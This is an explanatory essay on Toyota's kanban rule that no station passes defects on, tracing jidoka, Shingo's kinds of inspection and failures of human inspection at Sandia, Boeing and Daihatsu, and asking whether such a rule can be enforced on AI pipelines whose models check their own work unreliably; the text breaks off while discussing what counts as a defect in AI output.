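# Toyota's kanban rule against passing on defects, and whether it can be enforced on AI systems that check their own work unreliably

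## The kanban rule and the kinds of checking behind it

Kanban is a method of controlling production that the Japanese car maker Toyota developed after the Second World War, largely under the engineer Taiichi Ohno. The word means "signboard". Cards travel with the parts through the factory, and each step of production makes or moves parts only when a card calls for them. Toyota has a short list of rules for using the cards, and one is that no step may send a defective item to the next.

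A similar rule for artificial intelligence (AI) would require someone or something to check every output before a tool, another AI model or a person used it. AI systems often miss their own mistakes, so it is far from clear that anyone could enforce such a rule on them. Much depends on how factories enforce their rule, particularly on what workers consult when they check their own work.

### Cards, withdrawals and small stocks

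A station here means a step in a process that receives work, changes it and passes it on. The hand-off is when one station's output becomes the next station's input.

At Toyota, each station takes parts from the station before it, which then makes replacements. Toyota took the idea partly from American supermarkets, where shoppers take what they need from the shelf and staff replace what has gone. In many other factories, a planning office sends each station a schedule, and the station pushes its finished parts forward whether or not anyone needs them yet.

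Lecture slides from MIT distinguish two kinds of card. A withdrawal kanban gives the quantity that the later station must take, and a production-ordering kanban gives the quantity that the earlier station must make. Suppose one station drills brackets, twenty to a box, and the next welds them to a frame. When the welder opens a new box, he takes off its withdrawal card, and a carrier brings the card to the store beside the drill to collect another full box. The carrier removes the production card from that box and leaves it for the driller, who makes twenty brackets for each card he receives and none otherwise.

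The number of cards therefore caps the number of parts in the factory. Toyota describes on its website how each process keeps stocks as small as the loop allows, with a store for the next process to draw on and just enough material to refill it before the next pick-up. Other objects can serve the same purpose as cards. Toyota (1973), a handbook from the years when the company was teaching the system to its suppliers, gives the example of the carts that carry finished engines to the assembly line. When no cart is empty, the engine line stops because there is nowhere to put another engine.

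Small stocks also change what happens to a bad part. A welder with a thousand spare brackets who finds a cracked one drops it in a bin and takes another without telling the driller. If there are only twenty spares, a handful of cracked brackets would leave the welder short before the next box is due. Toyota wrote in the handbook that when a plant cut its staff and stocks, defects came to light that workers had been reworking on the spot. In one example, a design fault meant that a tapped hole did not match its screw. Workers at the later station corrected the hole every time without telling anyone, so the fault stayed in the design.

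### The rule, its number and its reasons

Ohno listed the rules of kanban in a table in his book *Toyota Production System* (1978). *Notes from Toyota Production System* (2018), a reader's extracts from the book, quotes the rule on defects: "Defective products are not sent on to the subsequent process." Ohno adds that the result is goods that are 100% free of defects. The table pairs each rule with a function of kanban, which for this rule is to prevent defects by identifying the process that makes them.

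The ban on passing on defects is fifth of six rules in Ohno's table, which Athenarium's *Enduring lessons in business, production, and management from Taiichi Ohno* reproduces with numbers, and first of six in the 1973 handbook. The lists also differ in content. Ohno has a separate rule that every item must carry its card, which in the handbook is only a detail of the second rule, on picking up parts. The handbook has rules about levelling production and stabilising the process that Ohno's table lacks. AllAboutLean's *Toyota’s Six Rules for Kanban* criticises the handbook for mixing conditions for starting a kanban system with advice on maintaining one, and treats the list more as inspiration than as a set of rules.

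The rule's number matters little, but the handbook's order has some logic to it. The rule after the ban on defects is that the later station picks up its parts from the earlier one. Toyota argued that a station that keeps the ban can find its own defects and supply parts of the right quality without information from anyone else. But it can't learn from its own work how many parts the next station needs, or when, so the next station should come and get them. The argument assumes that a station can judge quality on its own. That is reasonable for a drilled hole and a gauge, but it is the assumption most likely to fail when the station is an AI model.

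Toyota gave its reasons for the ban in the same place. Making a defective item uses material, machine time and labour on something nobody can sell, which the company called the worst kind of waste. If no station passes defects on, the station that made a defect finds out about it at once. If that station does nothing, either the next station runs out of parts and stops, or bad parts pile up where they were made, so that managers and supervisors see the problem and have to prevent it from recurring. According to the extracts in *Notes from Toyota Production System*, Ohno wanted a system in which the process that makes defects "feels the pinch".

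These reasons go beyond the rule's wording. A machine that silently threw away every bad bracket would satisfy the wording, since no defective item would reach the welder, but it would defeat the purpose because the driller would keep drilling bad brackets. Toyota wanted the rule to protect the next station and also to make the trouble hard to ignore at the station that caused it.

A workable definition of a defect is an output's failure to meet the standard the next station relies on. Ohno extended the term to cover defective work as well as defective parts, meaning work done without proper standards or method, because such work eventually produces bad parts.

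### Jidoka and the andon signal

Toyota wrote in the handbook that, to ensure that defects are never passed on, the machine or the work must stop automatically when a defect appears. Toyota calls this principle *jidoka*, which English writers often render as "autonomation". The name is a written pun on the usual Japanese word for "automation", made by adding the sign for a person to the character that means "move".

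Jidoka is usually traced to Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, who built a loom that stopped when a thread broke. According to an editor's note in the English edition of the handbook, an American company had patented the idea nearly twenty years earlier. A loom without the device would go on weaving faulty cloth until someone noticed, so someone had to stand and watch it, whereas one person could look after many looms that needed attention only when they stopped. Jidoka saves both cloth and labour, and Toyota has always given both as reasons for it.

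In *TPS and Jidoka*, Smalley interviewed Tomo Harada, who spent 35 years at Toyota and helped start its Kamigo engine plant. Harada's examples show that much of jidoka consists of measuring instruments. One machine measures a crankshaft's journals (the round surfaces on which it turns) while grinding them, and stops if they come out too large or too small. Other machines do not start unless air pads sense that the part is in the right place. After a drill makes its hole, a detector checks whether the drill has broken. On the engine assembly line, where a worker may have to choose among six types of alternator, a bulb lights over the right bin, and a light curtain in front of the bins stops the line if the worker does not take the right part.

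According to Harada, some conditions are much harder to watch, such as the concentration of a quenching bath, the load on a spindle's bearings, and the sharpness of a cutting tool. All of them have to be right for every part to be good, but a passer-by would see none of them. Harada thought this was one reason jidoka gets less attention than the kanban cards, which anybody can see moving.

Where people do the work by hand, the worker stops the line. Toyota wrote in 1973 that, to put it in an extreme way, every worker would carry a switch and stop the line the moment anything seemed odd. The first thing to teach a newcomer was how to stop the line. If a job took 70 seconds and the line allowed 60, the line should stop for ten seconds in every cycle until engineers and supervisors found a way to shorten the job. The worker must not skip part of the job to save the ten seconds.

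The signal for all this is the *andon*, a board of lamps above the line. According to Harada, it began as a light on each machine, because supervisors with many machines and few people needed to see which one had stopped. *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (Lean Blog, 2026), by the consultant Mark Graban, quotes Toyota's own description of how the andon works. Pulling a cord lights a numbered lamp and calls a supervisor, while the line keeps moving until the next "fixed position", the point at which everyone on the line has completed one job. If the supervisor and the worker solve the problem before then, the line need not stop. In popular accounts, by contrast, the whole line halts when the worker pulls the cord.

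That stop comes at the end of one complete job, where the car would pass to the next station, so the fixed position works as a gate, meaning a check that an output must pass before hand-off and that can hold it back. Harada mentions one exception, in which a team leader who cannot repair the part within the cycle may tag it for repair off the line later. The tagged car presumably travels on with its defect, which the rule as worded would forbid. But everyone further along knows from the tag not to rely on the faulty part, and preventing that reliance was arguably the purpose of the ban.

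Graban argues that most workers in most companies will not pull the cord unless supervisors treat a mistaken pull as a good catch. Pulling it immediately lights a lamp and brings a supervisor over, and the worker may be held responsible for a false alarm. If he lets the defect pass, the consequences fall later on somebody else. Graban bases this on his experience as a consultant and gives no measurements, though the direction of the incentive is hard to doubt. Even in a factory, then, somebody has to enforce the rule, mostly by how they respond to false alarms.

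### Shingo's kinds of inspection

The terms for these kinds of checks come from Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer who worked at Toyota. Shingo (1986), in *Zero quality control*, titled one chapter "Inspections don't reduce defects". He was referring to what he called judgement inspection, in which someone at the end of the line sorts good products from bad. This inspection can keep a bad product from the customer, but the process goes on making bad products at the same rate.

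Grout and Downs, in *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*, explain the two alternatives that Shingo preferred. In informative inspection, the checker reports each defect back to the process so that somebody can change its cause. In source inspection, someone checks before the work starts whether the conditions for good work are present. Shingo reasoned that workers' errors cause defects, but that an error need not become a defect if someone catches it first. *Informative Inspection and Daily Work* reproduces his diagram, which shows this idea as two loops. The short loop runs from an error back to its cause before any defect exists, and the long one passes through the finished defect.

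Informative inspection has two forms, which differ in who does the checking. Here, the maker is the person or system that produces an output, and the checker is the person or system that judges it before hand-off. In a self-check, or self-inspection, the maker is also the checker. In a successive check, the next station inspects the previous station's work as well as doing its own.

Shingo ranked these checks by how soon they find a defect, because he thought that faster feedback improves quality faster. For the same reason, he considered statistical sampling too slow. Final inspection finds a defect last. A successive check finds it at the next station, and a self-check finds it immediately, while the worker may still remember what changed between the last good piece and the first bad one. He therefore preferred self-checks to successive checks wherever possible, and source inspection to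 both.

One might want a check to be independent as well as fast. The manufacturer Quartzdyne has put dozens of successive checks into its factory, and Quartzdyne's *Improving Quality* sets out its conditions for them. The checker must inspect every item, and people who did not do the work must judge it objectively. News of a defect must go straight back to the operator responsible, who stops to take stock and corrects the cause. Having somebody else judge makes the check independent but adds a short delay. Shingo's ranking holds when workers can see their own defects as well as a colleague can, because the delay then brings no benefit, but it may well reverse when they cannot.

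Toyota's handbook calls for self-inspection, in which workers check every product they make and treat the next process as the customer. Workers at fast presses couldn't look at each piece as it fell, so Toyota let 50 or 100 pieces gather on the chute and had workers inspect the first and last. If both were good, the whole group went to the pallet. If the last was bad, the worker looked for the piece where the trouble began and threw out the bad ones. Toyota counted this as a kind of total inspection, which is right only for faults that persist once they start, as when a chipped die marks every later sheet. An intermittent fault could affect pieces in the middle of the group and go undetected.

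Toyota thought much less of inspection outside the process. It wrote that such inspection adds nothing to the product, and that no customer will pay extra because the factory tested a part ten times. The handbook still includes inspectors, but as teachers. If a worker fits the wrong part, the inspector should find out whether the parts were in the wrong order, the stop button was out of reach, or the instructions were hard to read. Toyota judged inspectors by whether defects fell to zero, not by how many they caught.

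### What a self-check consults

All of this depends heavily on self-inspection, and people are not good at it. Toyota acknowledged in the handbook that even careful workers make mistakes, especially when they measure while doing something else or work through a checklist. Its remedy was *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing, a simple device that prevents a mistake or makes it obvious at once. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, a chapter of a US government book on safety in health care, defines the practice more broadly as using features of a process or design to prevent errors or their bad effects.

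Grout and Downs retell an early example of Shingo's about a small switch with two push buttons. The worker has to put a spring under each button and sometimes forgets one, which nobody can see once the switch is closed. The remedy is to have the worker count two springs from the bin into a dish before starting each switch, then assemble the switch from the dish. If a spring is left in the dish at the end, the switch lacks one, and the worker opens it and puts the spring in.

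This is self-inspection, because the worker checks his own work. He does so by looking at whether a dish is empty, which does not depend on how confident he is. If he had to ask himself whether he did the job properly, he would be a poor judge, because he forgot the spring without noticing.

General Motors used an electrical version of the idea, in a case Grout and Downs take from a 1987 article. A machine welded nuts to a sheet-metal panel, feeding them in from underneath, where the operator couldn't see them. If the feed jammed, the machine still ran its cycle and produced a panel without a nut. Sometimes nobody noticed until the car had been welded together and a worker had nothing to screw a bolt into. Engineers drilled a hole through the electrode that holds the nut and ran an insulated wire through it, so that the wire could touch only the nut. Current then flowed only when a nut was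 in place, and without current the machine stayed idle.

Grout and Downs class this check as source inspection because it comes before the weld. The missing nut never becomes a defect. In its virtual factory tour, Toyota describes one of its own devices, a poka-yoke that is linked to a worker's electric screwdriver and checks for loose screws. A red lamp alerts the worker if there is a problem.

Each of these devices checks for one known mistake, so a factory needs a great many of them. Shingo's book has 112 examples. The dish catches a forgotten spring, but it would miss a cracked spring or one that went in crooked. If the worker counts out only one spring by mistake, the empty dish will wrongly suggest that none is missing. The current through the weld nut shows only that a piece of metal is present, not whether its thread or the weld that follows is good.

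Toyota's workers do sometimes rely on their own judgement. The handbook lists inspection by eye alongside gauges and poka-yoke, and anyone who thinks something looks wrong can pull the cord. But where the company wanted to be sure, it preferred a device to a worker's opinion. In Grout and Downs's account of self-checks, too, workers use poka-yoke devices to assess their own work. Toyota's example therefore gives only limited support to the claim that makers can check themselves, because devices such as the dish and the wire do much of the checking.

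### Stations made of AI

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text that responds to text with more text, such as an answer, a summary or computer code. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It may search the web, run a program or send a message, then use the result to choose its next action. Engineers build a pipeline by connecting several such steps so that one model's output feeds a tool or another model. Each step is a station in the sense used above, and each transfer between steps is a hand-off. The last hand-off is often to a person.

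In the simplest form of self-inspection, a model is asked to check its own answer. This is like asking the worker whether he remembered the spring. The model can reread the answer, but whatever led it to write a wrong answer may also lead it to approve one. Having the model run its code against a set of tests and read the result is closer to giving the worker a dish for the springs.

Any checker can go wrong in two directions. It can pass a defective output, which is a false accept, or hold back a good one, which is a false reject. The false accept rate is the share of defective outputs that the check lets through, and the false reject rate is the share of good outputs that it holds back. Neither means much alone, because a gate that blocks everything has a false accept rate of zero. What the next station experiences is the escape rate, the share of outputs passed on that are defective. If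 *d* is the share of outputs that are defective before the check, *a* the false accept rate and *r* the false reject rate, then

escape rate = *da* / (*da* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)).

Suppose a checker lets through 20% of defective outputs and holds back 5% of good ones. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are defective, it passes 20 bad outputs and 855 good ones, so about 2.3% of what reaches the next station is defective. If a worse maker produces 500 defective outputs out of 1,000, the same checker passes 100 bad outputs and 475 good ones, and that share rises to about 17%. This makes Toyota's insistence on sending defects back to be fixed at their source look sensible, because the share of defects reaching the next station depends on the maker as well as the checker.

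### The argument against enforcing the rule on AI

The case that the rule cannot carry over from factories to AI has five premises.

1. To enforce the rule, someone or something must tell bad outputs from good ones before hand-off.
2. Many AI outputs have no fixed standard by which to call them bad or good.
3. AI models cannot reliably spot their own defects.
4. Other judges, whether models or people, miss the same defects or cannot keep up with the volume.
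5. Mechanical checks, such as tests and proofs, cover too little of what AI systems produce.

Therefore nobody can enforce the rule on AI systems.

The worry about standards has support within the mistake-proofing tradition. The technology company KaiNexus reports John Grout's view that mistake-proofing probably will not work unless the correct answer is known in advance. It suits slips and errors in applying a known rule, but does much less for what Grout calls knowledge-based errors, which arise when somebody has to think, as in medical diagnosis or a new engineering problem. His example is a driver at a traffic light that stays red for several minutes. No rule covers the case, so no device could hold the driver to the right answer. People now ask AI models to do a fair amount of work of this kind, but also a fair amount of work with a known standard, such as writing programs that have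 to pass tests.

Together, the premises about self-inspection, other judges and mechanical checks are meant to cover every kind of checker. Each is a claim about how well AI systems, people or tests perform, so evidence could overturn it. Each is also about one kind of checker alone. A combination might be good enough even if no single kind is, provided that its members do not all miss the same defects.

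Source inspection challenges the opening premise. The wire in the electrode keeps bad panels from the next station without sorting them from good ones, because it acts before a panel exists. If AI systems allow similar checks on the instructions, data and tools a model has before it starts, then part of the rule can be enforced without anyone judging an output.

"Enforce" is also ambiguous. Toyota's rule is that no defective item passes. The AI version, that no unchecked output passes, is weaker. An engineer can meet it by building the pipeline so that nothing moves on without a verdict from some checker, however poor. The five premises mainly concern the stronger rule, which requires a check good enough to stop the defects. The argument needs to specify how low the escape rate must be before that rule counts as enforced, but it doesn't.

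## How inspection fails in factories

The argument against enforcing the rule on AI depends partly on AI systems being unreliable checkers, but human inspectors in factories are unreliable too. Researchers have studied factory inspection since the early twentieth century, and inspectors miss defects more often than most people would expect.

### Inspectors of nuclear weapons parts

Sandia National Laboratories, an American centre for nuclear weapons engineering, tested 82 people who inspect weapons parts for a living. Judi See reported the results in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*. The inspectors examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect and rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the good ones.

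*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a set of slides on the design of an experiment, describes how inspectors checked foil tabs from components critical to both detonation and safety. They looked for creases, tears, fingerprints, misplaced foil and similar faults. Some faults were a matter of degree; for example, a small fold in the foil was acceptable but a larger one was not. The participants had routinely inspected parts in their jobs for at least a year, and they trained to 90% accuracy before the experiment began. They spent about a minute on each tab. Even so, early results showed accuracy ranging from roughly 10% for some kinds of defect to 90% for others, so average accuracy is a poor guide to the risk from any particular fault.

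These inspectors had a false accept rate of 15% and a false reject rate of 35%. If 100 of 1,000 tabs were defective, they would pass 15 bad tabs and 585 good ones, an escape rate of 2.5%. They would also throw out 400 tabs, 315 of them good. If only ten tabs in 1,000 were defective, they would discard nearly 350 good tabs to catch eight or nine bad ones. A weapons laboratory may accept that much scrap, but few other manufacturers could. See put the industry average for catching defects at 80%, so even with the heavy scrap, these inspectors' 85% was only a small improvement.

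The experiment also tested whether inspectors know when they are likely to be wrong. Inspectors rated their confidence in every verdict, and a second inspector rechecked only the tabs that an earlier one had judged with low or medium confidence. This would save a lot of work if most of the mistakes were among those tabs. In 2014 See thought the early data gave some hope for this approach, but in the final analysis of the data it was neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve accuracy.

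This is probably because such a scheme can correct a mistake only if the inspector who made it had doubts. An inspector who overlooks a crease may be quite sure the tab is clean. The tabs that do raise doubts are often borderline, such as one with a fold close to the permitted size, and a second inspector with the same training will find them hard too. If inspectors had doubts about half of their misses and the second inspector caught 60% of those, the false accept rate would fall only from 15% to 10.5%. The second inspector would also overturn some correct verdicts.

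### Rare defects, long shifts and short deadlines

Sandia's inspectors had a fairly typical error rate. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts the usual error rate for complex inspection at 20% to 30%. Only very simple accept-or-reject tasks have error rates as low as one in a thousand. Inspectors normally miss defects much more often than they raise false alarms, though the reverse happened with the foil tabs. In recent studies of liquid penetrant testing, where an inspector looks for dye that has seeped into surface cracks, people detected only about half of the flaws.

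Hiring better inspectors is difficult. Ann Speed ran seven studies with more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners, using tests of eyesight, attention and reasoning to try to predict who would do well. No test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy. See's review of the older literature also found that there is no defect that every inspector detects, and that detection varies over time.

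People get worse at finding things when those things are rare. In laboratory tests of this, people look through a series of images and report whether each contains a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rare raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

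Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. They separated sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. Sensitivity barely changed, but the criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect that made people readier to say nothing was there. The true figure may be lower, because the smaller studies showed the biggest shifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of images.

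This is awkward for a factory that takes Toyota's rule seriously, because inspectors miss a larger share of defects as the makers improve. Suppose an inspector misses 10% of defects when half of the parts are bad, and 40% when one part in a hundred is. Out of 1,000 parts, 50 bad ones get past in the first case and four in the second. The factory is still far better off with good makers, but in the second case an inspector who missed only 10% would have let through just one.

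Telling inspectors after every item whether they were right increased the shift by almost another standard deviation. An inspector who hears "correct, nothing there" a hundred times in a row mostly learns to expect nothing. Shingo also wanted fast feedback, but for the person who made the defect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one research team tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. The only one that helped was inserting short periods in which targets were common, and it also produced more false alarms.

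These experiments used letters on screens, X-rays and baggage, so the percentages may not carry over to a factory, though the problem probably does. Colin Drury, writing with See, noted that human detection becomes ineffective when only one part in a million is defective. Manufacturers with so few defects look for early signs of trouble, such as a drift in a part's average size. This approach is close to Shingo's source inspection.

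Long shifts and time pressure both make inspection worse, though the evidence is less clear about how much. See and colleagues reported a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection. Inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and report defects that are not there when they have too much. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, described two power plants where examiners missed flaws in ultrasonic recordings that were clearly visible on later review. Specialists it interviewed named time pressure as one of the things that make such examinations unreliable.

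### Boeing's plan for mechanics to verify their own work

On an aircraft assembly line, a quality inspector usually checks and signs for each job a mechanic does. In December 2018 Boeing told its machinists' union that it would remove thousands of these checks. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Boeing overhauls quality controls* (2019), the plan's leader was vice-president of quality Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, who had worked for Toyota in California and used car manufacturing as his model.

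The case for letting mechanics check their own work was reasonable. Boeing's data showed that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at spotting defects, a figure close to Sandia's. The company wanted to prevent defects by simplifying parts, reordering the work and providing better tools. One was an electronic ribbon that a mechanic slipped into the gaps where a 787's wing meets its body. It measured the gap at each of 120 bolts and sent the readings straight to the workshop that made the shims to fill them. Gonzalez-Beltran said that everybody depended on a second person coming round, and that he wanted to give mechanics the respect and the tools to confirm their own work. Another reason, listed in internal talking points for managers, was that mechanics would no longer have to wait for an inspector.

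The ribbon is much like the device-based self-checks that Shingo favoured. But the plan also replaced inspection of every item with a check on one part in every 100 or 1,000, and Shingo had thought sampling too slow. The 87% figure is also weaker support for the plan than it seems. If inspectors catch 87 of every 100 defects, 13 get past them. Without inspectors, mechanics would need to leave 87% fewer defects to get the same result. According to an internal Boeing chart, defects per aircraft fell by 20% between 2017 and 2018. This calculation is somewhat unfair to Boeing, which said that it would remove checks only where there were already few defects, that it would keep them for critical safety operations, and that later checks would catch the remaining defects.

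The union objected to the loss of jobs. Boeing had just over 3,000 inspectors around Seattle, and planned to cut about 450 posts in 2019 and perhaps as many again in 2020. The union also distrusted the data. Several inspectors said managers had pressed them to get defects fixed without recording them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft makers, had already confirmed a complaint about unrecorded repairs at Boeing's electrical plant in Everett. Gonzalez-Beltran called these isolated cases. If the inspectors were right, though, Boeing's reasoning was circular, because it was using the number of recorded defects to decide where it needed inspectors to record them.

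*Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* (Gates, 2019) describes an audit of work that Boeing's inspectors no longer checked in full. In three months, mechanics did 60,000 jobs that involved grounding electrical components so that a lightning strike could pass safely through the airframe. Auditors watched 1,200 of these jobs and found that 93% were done properly, below the required 95%. Boeing therefore had to put inspectors back on this work until ten aircraft in a row met the standard. A spokesman said that the system had worked as designed, which is fair, since the sample did reveal the problem. But a rate of 93% implies about 4,200 faulty jobs in those three months, and the 95% standard would still have allowed 3,000.

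### The FAA's refusals and Boeing's reversal

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' memo *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (June 2024) traces a dispute over Boeing's inspections to 2016, when the FAA objected to a policy that let manufacturing technicians accept certain tests without the authority to do so. The FAA sent three more letters in November 2017. Boeing had begun to replace inspections, in which someone physically examines the aircraft, with "verifications" based on data and analysis. The FAA called this "not acceptable", and Boeing promised in January 2018 to revise its documents. In 2019 Boeing said that the FAA understood and endorsed the changes, but letters that Senate staff later obtained suggest otherwise.

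In May 2021 the FAA objected again, this time to a Boeing programme that handed inspections to manufacturing staff. It found that some of them lacked the right training or certification, and that Boeing had no process for justifying the removal of a mandatory inspection. It also ruled that the quality department could not accept a functional test, in which someone operates a system to see whether it works, from the paperwork alone. If nobody from the department watched the test, the department could not know whether the recorded figures were accurate.

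The FAA was less opposed to self-inspection itself than these refusals may suggest. *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), a second September memo by staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quotes an FAA official recalling that the agency first responded, "we don't care who inspects, we just want it inspected". He complained that the people who took over the inspections were less skilled than those they replaced.

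Accounts differ on how many inspector positions Boeing cut. The September memo lists the elimination of 900 inspectors in 2019 and 2020 among Boeing's actions, but it cites the June memo, in which staff wrote only that Boeing aimed to eliminate 900 positions. Gates (2024), in *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work*, reported that union opposition and two fatal 737 MAX crashes kept Boeing from making the cuts. Boeing told him that it "did not reduce" these roles and had reinstated any checks it had removed. Boeing had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Senate figure seems to come from a report of a plan, so it is the weaker of the two accounts. Boeing's statement about reinstating checks does imply that it removed some.

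Gonzalez-Beltran left Boeing after inspections missed gaps in the fuselages of 787s. Elizabeth Lund, a later head of quality, told accident investigators that Boeing had undone much of the programme and had not properly examined its risks beforehand. The FAA told Senate staff that Boeing had completed the corrections the agency required. Boeing's quality department must now assess the risk before giving an inspection to manufacturing staff, and somebody else must approve the result.

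In 2024 Boeing still allowed self-inspection for some fabrication and sub-assembly work around Seattle and in Salt Lake City. The FAA acknowledged an apparent conflict of interest but thought the practice could succeed with the right training and surveillance. In Charleston, specially trained mechanics could sign off the work of fellow mechanics when inspectors were scarce, for example over the holidays.

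### The missing bolts and the final door check

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) gives the probable cause as Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately. Self-inspection is not part of that finding. Workers had opened the plug to repair some rivets without filling in the required record, and somebody closed it the next day without its four bolts. Because no record showed that the plug had been opened, no inspector came to check that it was closed properly.

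The gate in this case depended on paperwork from the people whose work it was meant to check. Nothing prompted an inspection, so even a perfect inspector would have made no difference. A factory that wants to check every piece of work therefore needs a way to find work that nobody has reported.

After the accident, about 35 FAA staff spent six weeks auditing 737 production. The September memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes a mechanic who could not take a required measurement because of the floor layout. He marked the operation complete anyway, because it "gets checked at the final door check". He said he had told his managers about the problem and they had not resolved it. Under Toyota's rule he should have stopped the work. The later check gave him a reason not to, so one of the door's two checks was not done. Whoever performed the final check would presumably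 have taken his mark to mean that somebody had already measured the gap.

He may also have been short of time, as many of his colleagues were. Boeing surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing staff in May 2024, and only 47% agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. By then the FAA had capped 737 production at 38 aircraft a month, compared with as many as 52 in 2018.

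Boeing responded to the accident by adding inspections, including a new checkpoint at the end of the line at Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that builds the 737's fuselage. Doug Ackerman, Boeing's head of quality, told Rosenblatt in October 2025 that he hoped to remove that checkpoint eventually (*Boeing expects more changes at supplier Spirit Aero as merger approaches*). He wanted, as Shingo would have, the shortest possible time between making a defect and finding it. Unlike the 2019 plan, this one keeps the inspectors and moves them closer to the work, and the final check stays until data show that the earlier checks can replace it.

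In July 2026 the FAA (2026) also allowed Boeing to resume issuing airworthiness certificates, the last step of production, for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA had been issuing them in alternate weeks, and over eight months the FAA's quality findings were comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own. A separate unit within Boeing issues the certificates under FAA oversight, so this is not a case of mechanics checking their own work. The findings do suggest that a manufacturer can judge its own products about as well as an outsider can, at least under the outsider's oversight.

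### The American rule for airline maintenance

Airlines work under a stricter rule than aircraft factories. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.371 Required inspection personnel* forbids anyone to perform a required inspection on their own work. Required inspections cover jobs that could endanger an aircraft if done badly, so mechanics may still check their own routine work. The inspector must also be properly trained and authorised, and work under the control of an inspection unit during the inspection. The airline must keep a list of the people it has authorised and the inspections each may perform.

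If the rule required only a different person to inspect the work, rather than an inspection unit, two mechanics working side by side could approve each other's jobs. A whistleblower told Senate staff that Boeing's programme in Charleston still permitted roughly this after the company had stopped mechanics there from inspecting their own work. In manufacturing, the law requires FAA-approved inspection procedures but leaves more room to argue over who carries them out, which is partly why Boeing and the FAA could argue for so long.

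### Falsified tests at Daihatsu

A different kind of failure occurred at Daihatsu, a small-car maker that Toyota wholly owns. In April 2023, Daihatsu admitted that it had altered door linings for side-collision tests. That December, an independent committee reported 174 further irregularities in Daihatsu's certification tests, the oldest from 1989. In some tests, staff had used a timer to set off an airbag that the car's sensors were supposed to trigger. The irregularities involved 64 models, including some sold under Toyota's name, and Daihatsu suspended shipments of all the models it had in production.

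These tests checked a design before sale, so they fall outside the kanban rule, which covers parts moving through a factory. They still show that a check relying on a device can fail when the people using it have a reason to cheat. Shingo's worker with the dish of springs has no such reason, because he wants to know whether he forgot one. The committee blamed the cheating at Daihatsu on very tight development schedules, which put staff under pressure to pass at the first attempt. The staff also controlled the test set-up, and they fitted the airbag timer deliberately.

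### Failures of the maker and failures of any inspector

An inspection failure comes from checking one's own work only if a stranger with the same training would have avoided it. Fatigue, haste and the rarity of defects would affect the stranger just as much, as would a vague standard, such as one for how large a fold in the foil may be. Sandia's inspectors had not made the tabs, and they still missed 15% of the bad ones.

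Shared habits are another cause of failure that can affect anyone. During the audit of 737 production, an FAA inspector watched a door mechanic take a one-inch piece of a ruler from his wallet, which he had used for at least three years to measure a gap. Nobody had calibrated or approved it. He had taught his trainee to use it and said that the other door mechanics did the same. A quality inspector had seen him use it but had come to accept it, so having a second person on the job added very little.

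Other failures would disappear, or at least shrink, if someone other than the maker did the checking. A maker who misread the instructions will probably misread them again when checking the result. A maker also knows what happened and can leave it out of the record, as with the door plug, or arrange the test to suit the product, as at Daihatsu. Makers also have a motive to pass defective work, because they usually lose time when a check fails. A separate checker is free of that motive only if they don't answer for the same schedule. The Boeing inspectors who said that managers had pressed them not to write up defects apparently did answer for it.

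## What counts as a defect in an AI system's output

The drawing for a drilled bracket gives the hole's diameter and its tolerance, which is how far the diameter may vary, so a worker with a gauge can tell whether the bracket is defective. The case against enforcing the rule on AI rests partly on the premise that many AI outputs have no fixed standard like this. If that is right, a better checker would not help with those outputs, because it would have nothing to check them against.

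ERA's *Defect*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, quotes the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management. It defines a defect as a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) "related to an intended or specified use". The word "intended" matters because people often intend a use without writing it down.

### Four kinds of standard

Some outputs have a formal specification, which states what is wanted in a language precise enough for a computer to test. For example, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, but it does not check whether the theorem as stated is the one somebody meant to prove.

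Other outputs have a known right answer. If a model gives 418 for 17 × 24, a calculator will show the error. An answer can fail this standard even when nearly all the work behind it is right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that asked for the sum of three numbers. In each of four attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found all three (48, 16 and 128) but then added their reciprocals, so the next station would have received about 0.09 instead of 192.

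A written list of criteria is useful when work can be done well in many ways. For example, a software patch (a change to a program's code) has no single right version, but reviewers can say beforehand that it must fix the fault, leave the rest of the program working and follow the project's conventions. Programmers turn some of these criteria into tests, which run the code and check that the result is as expected.

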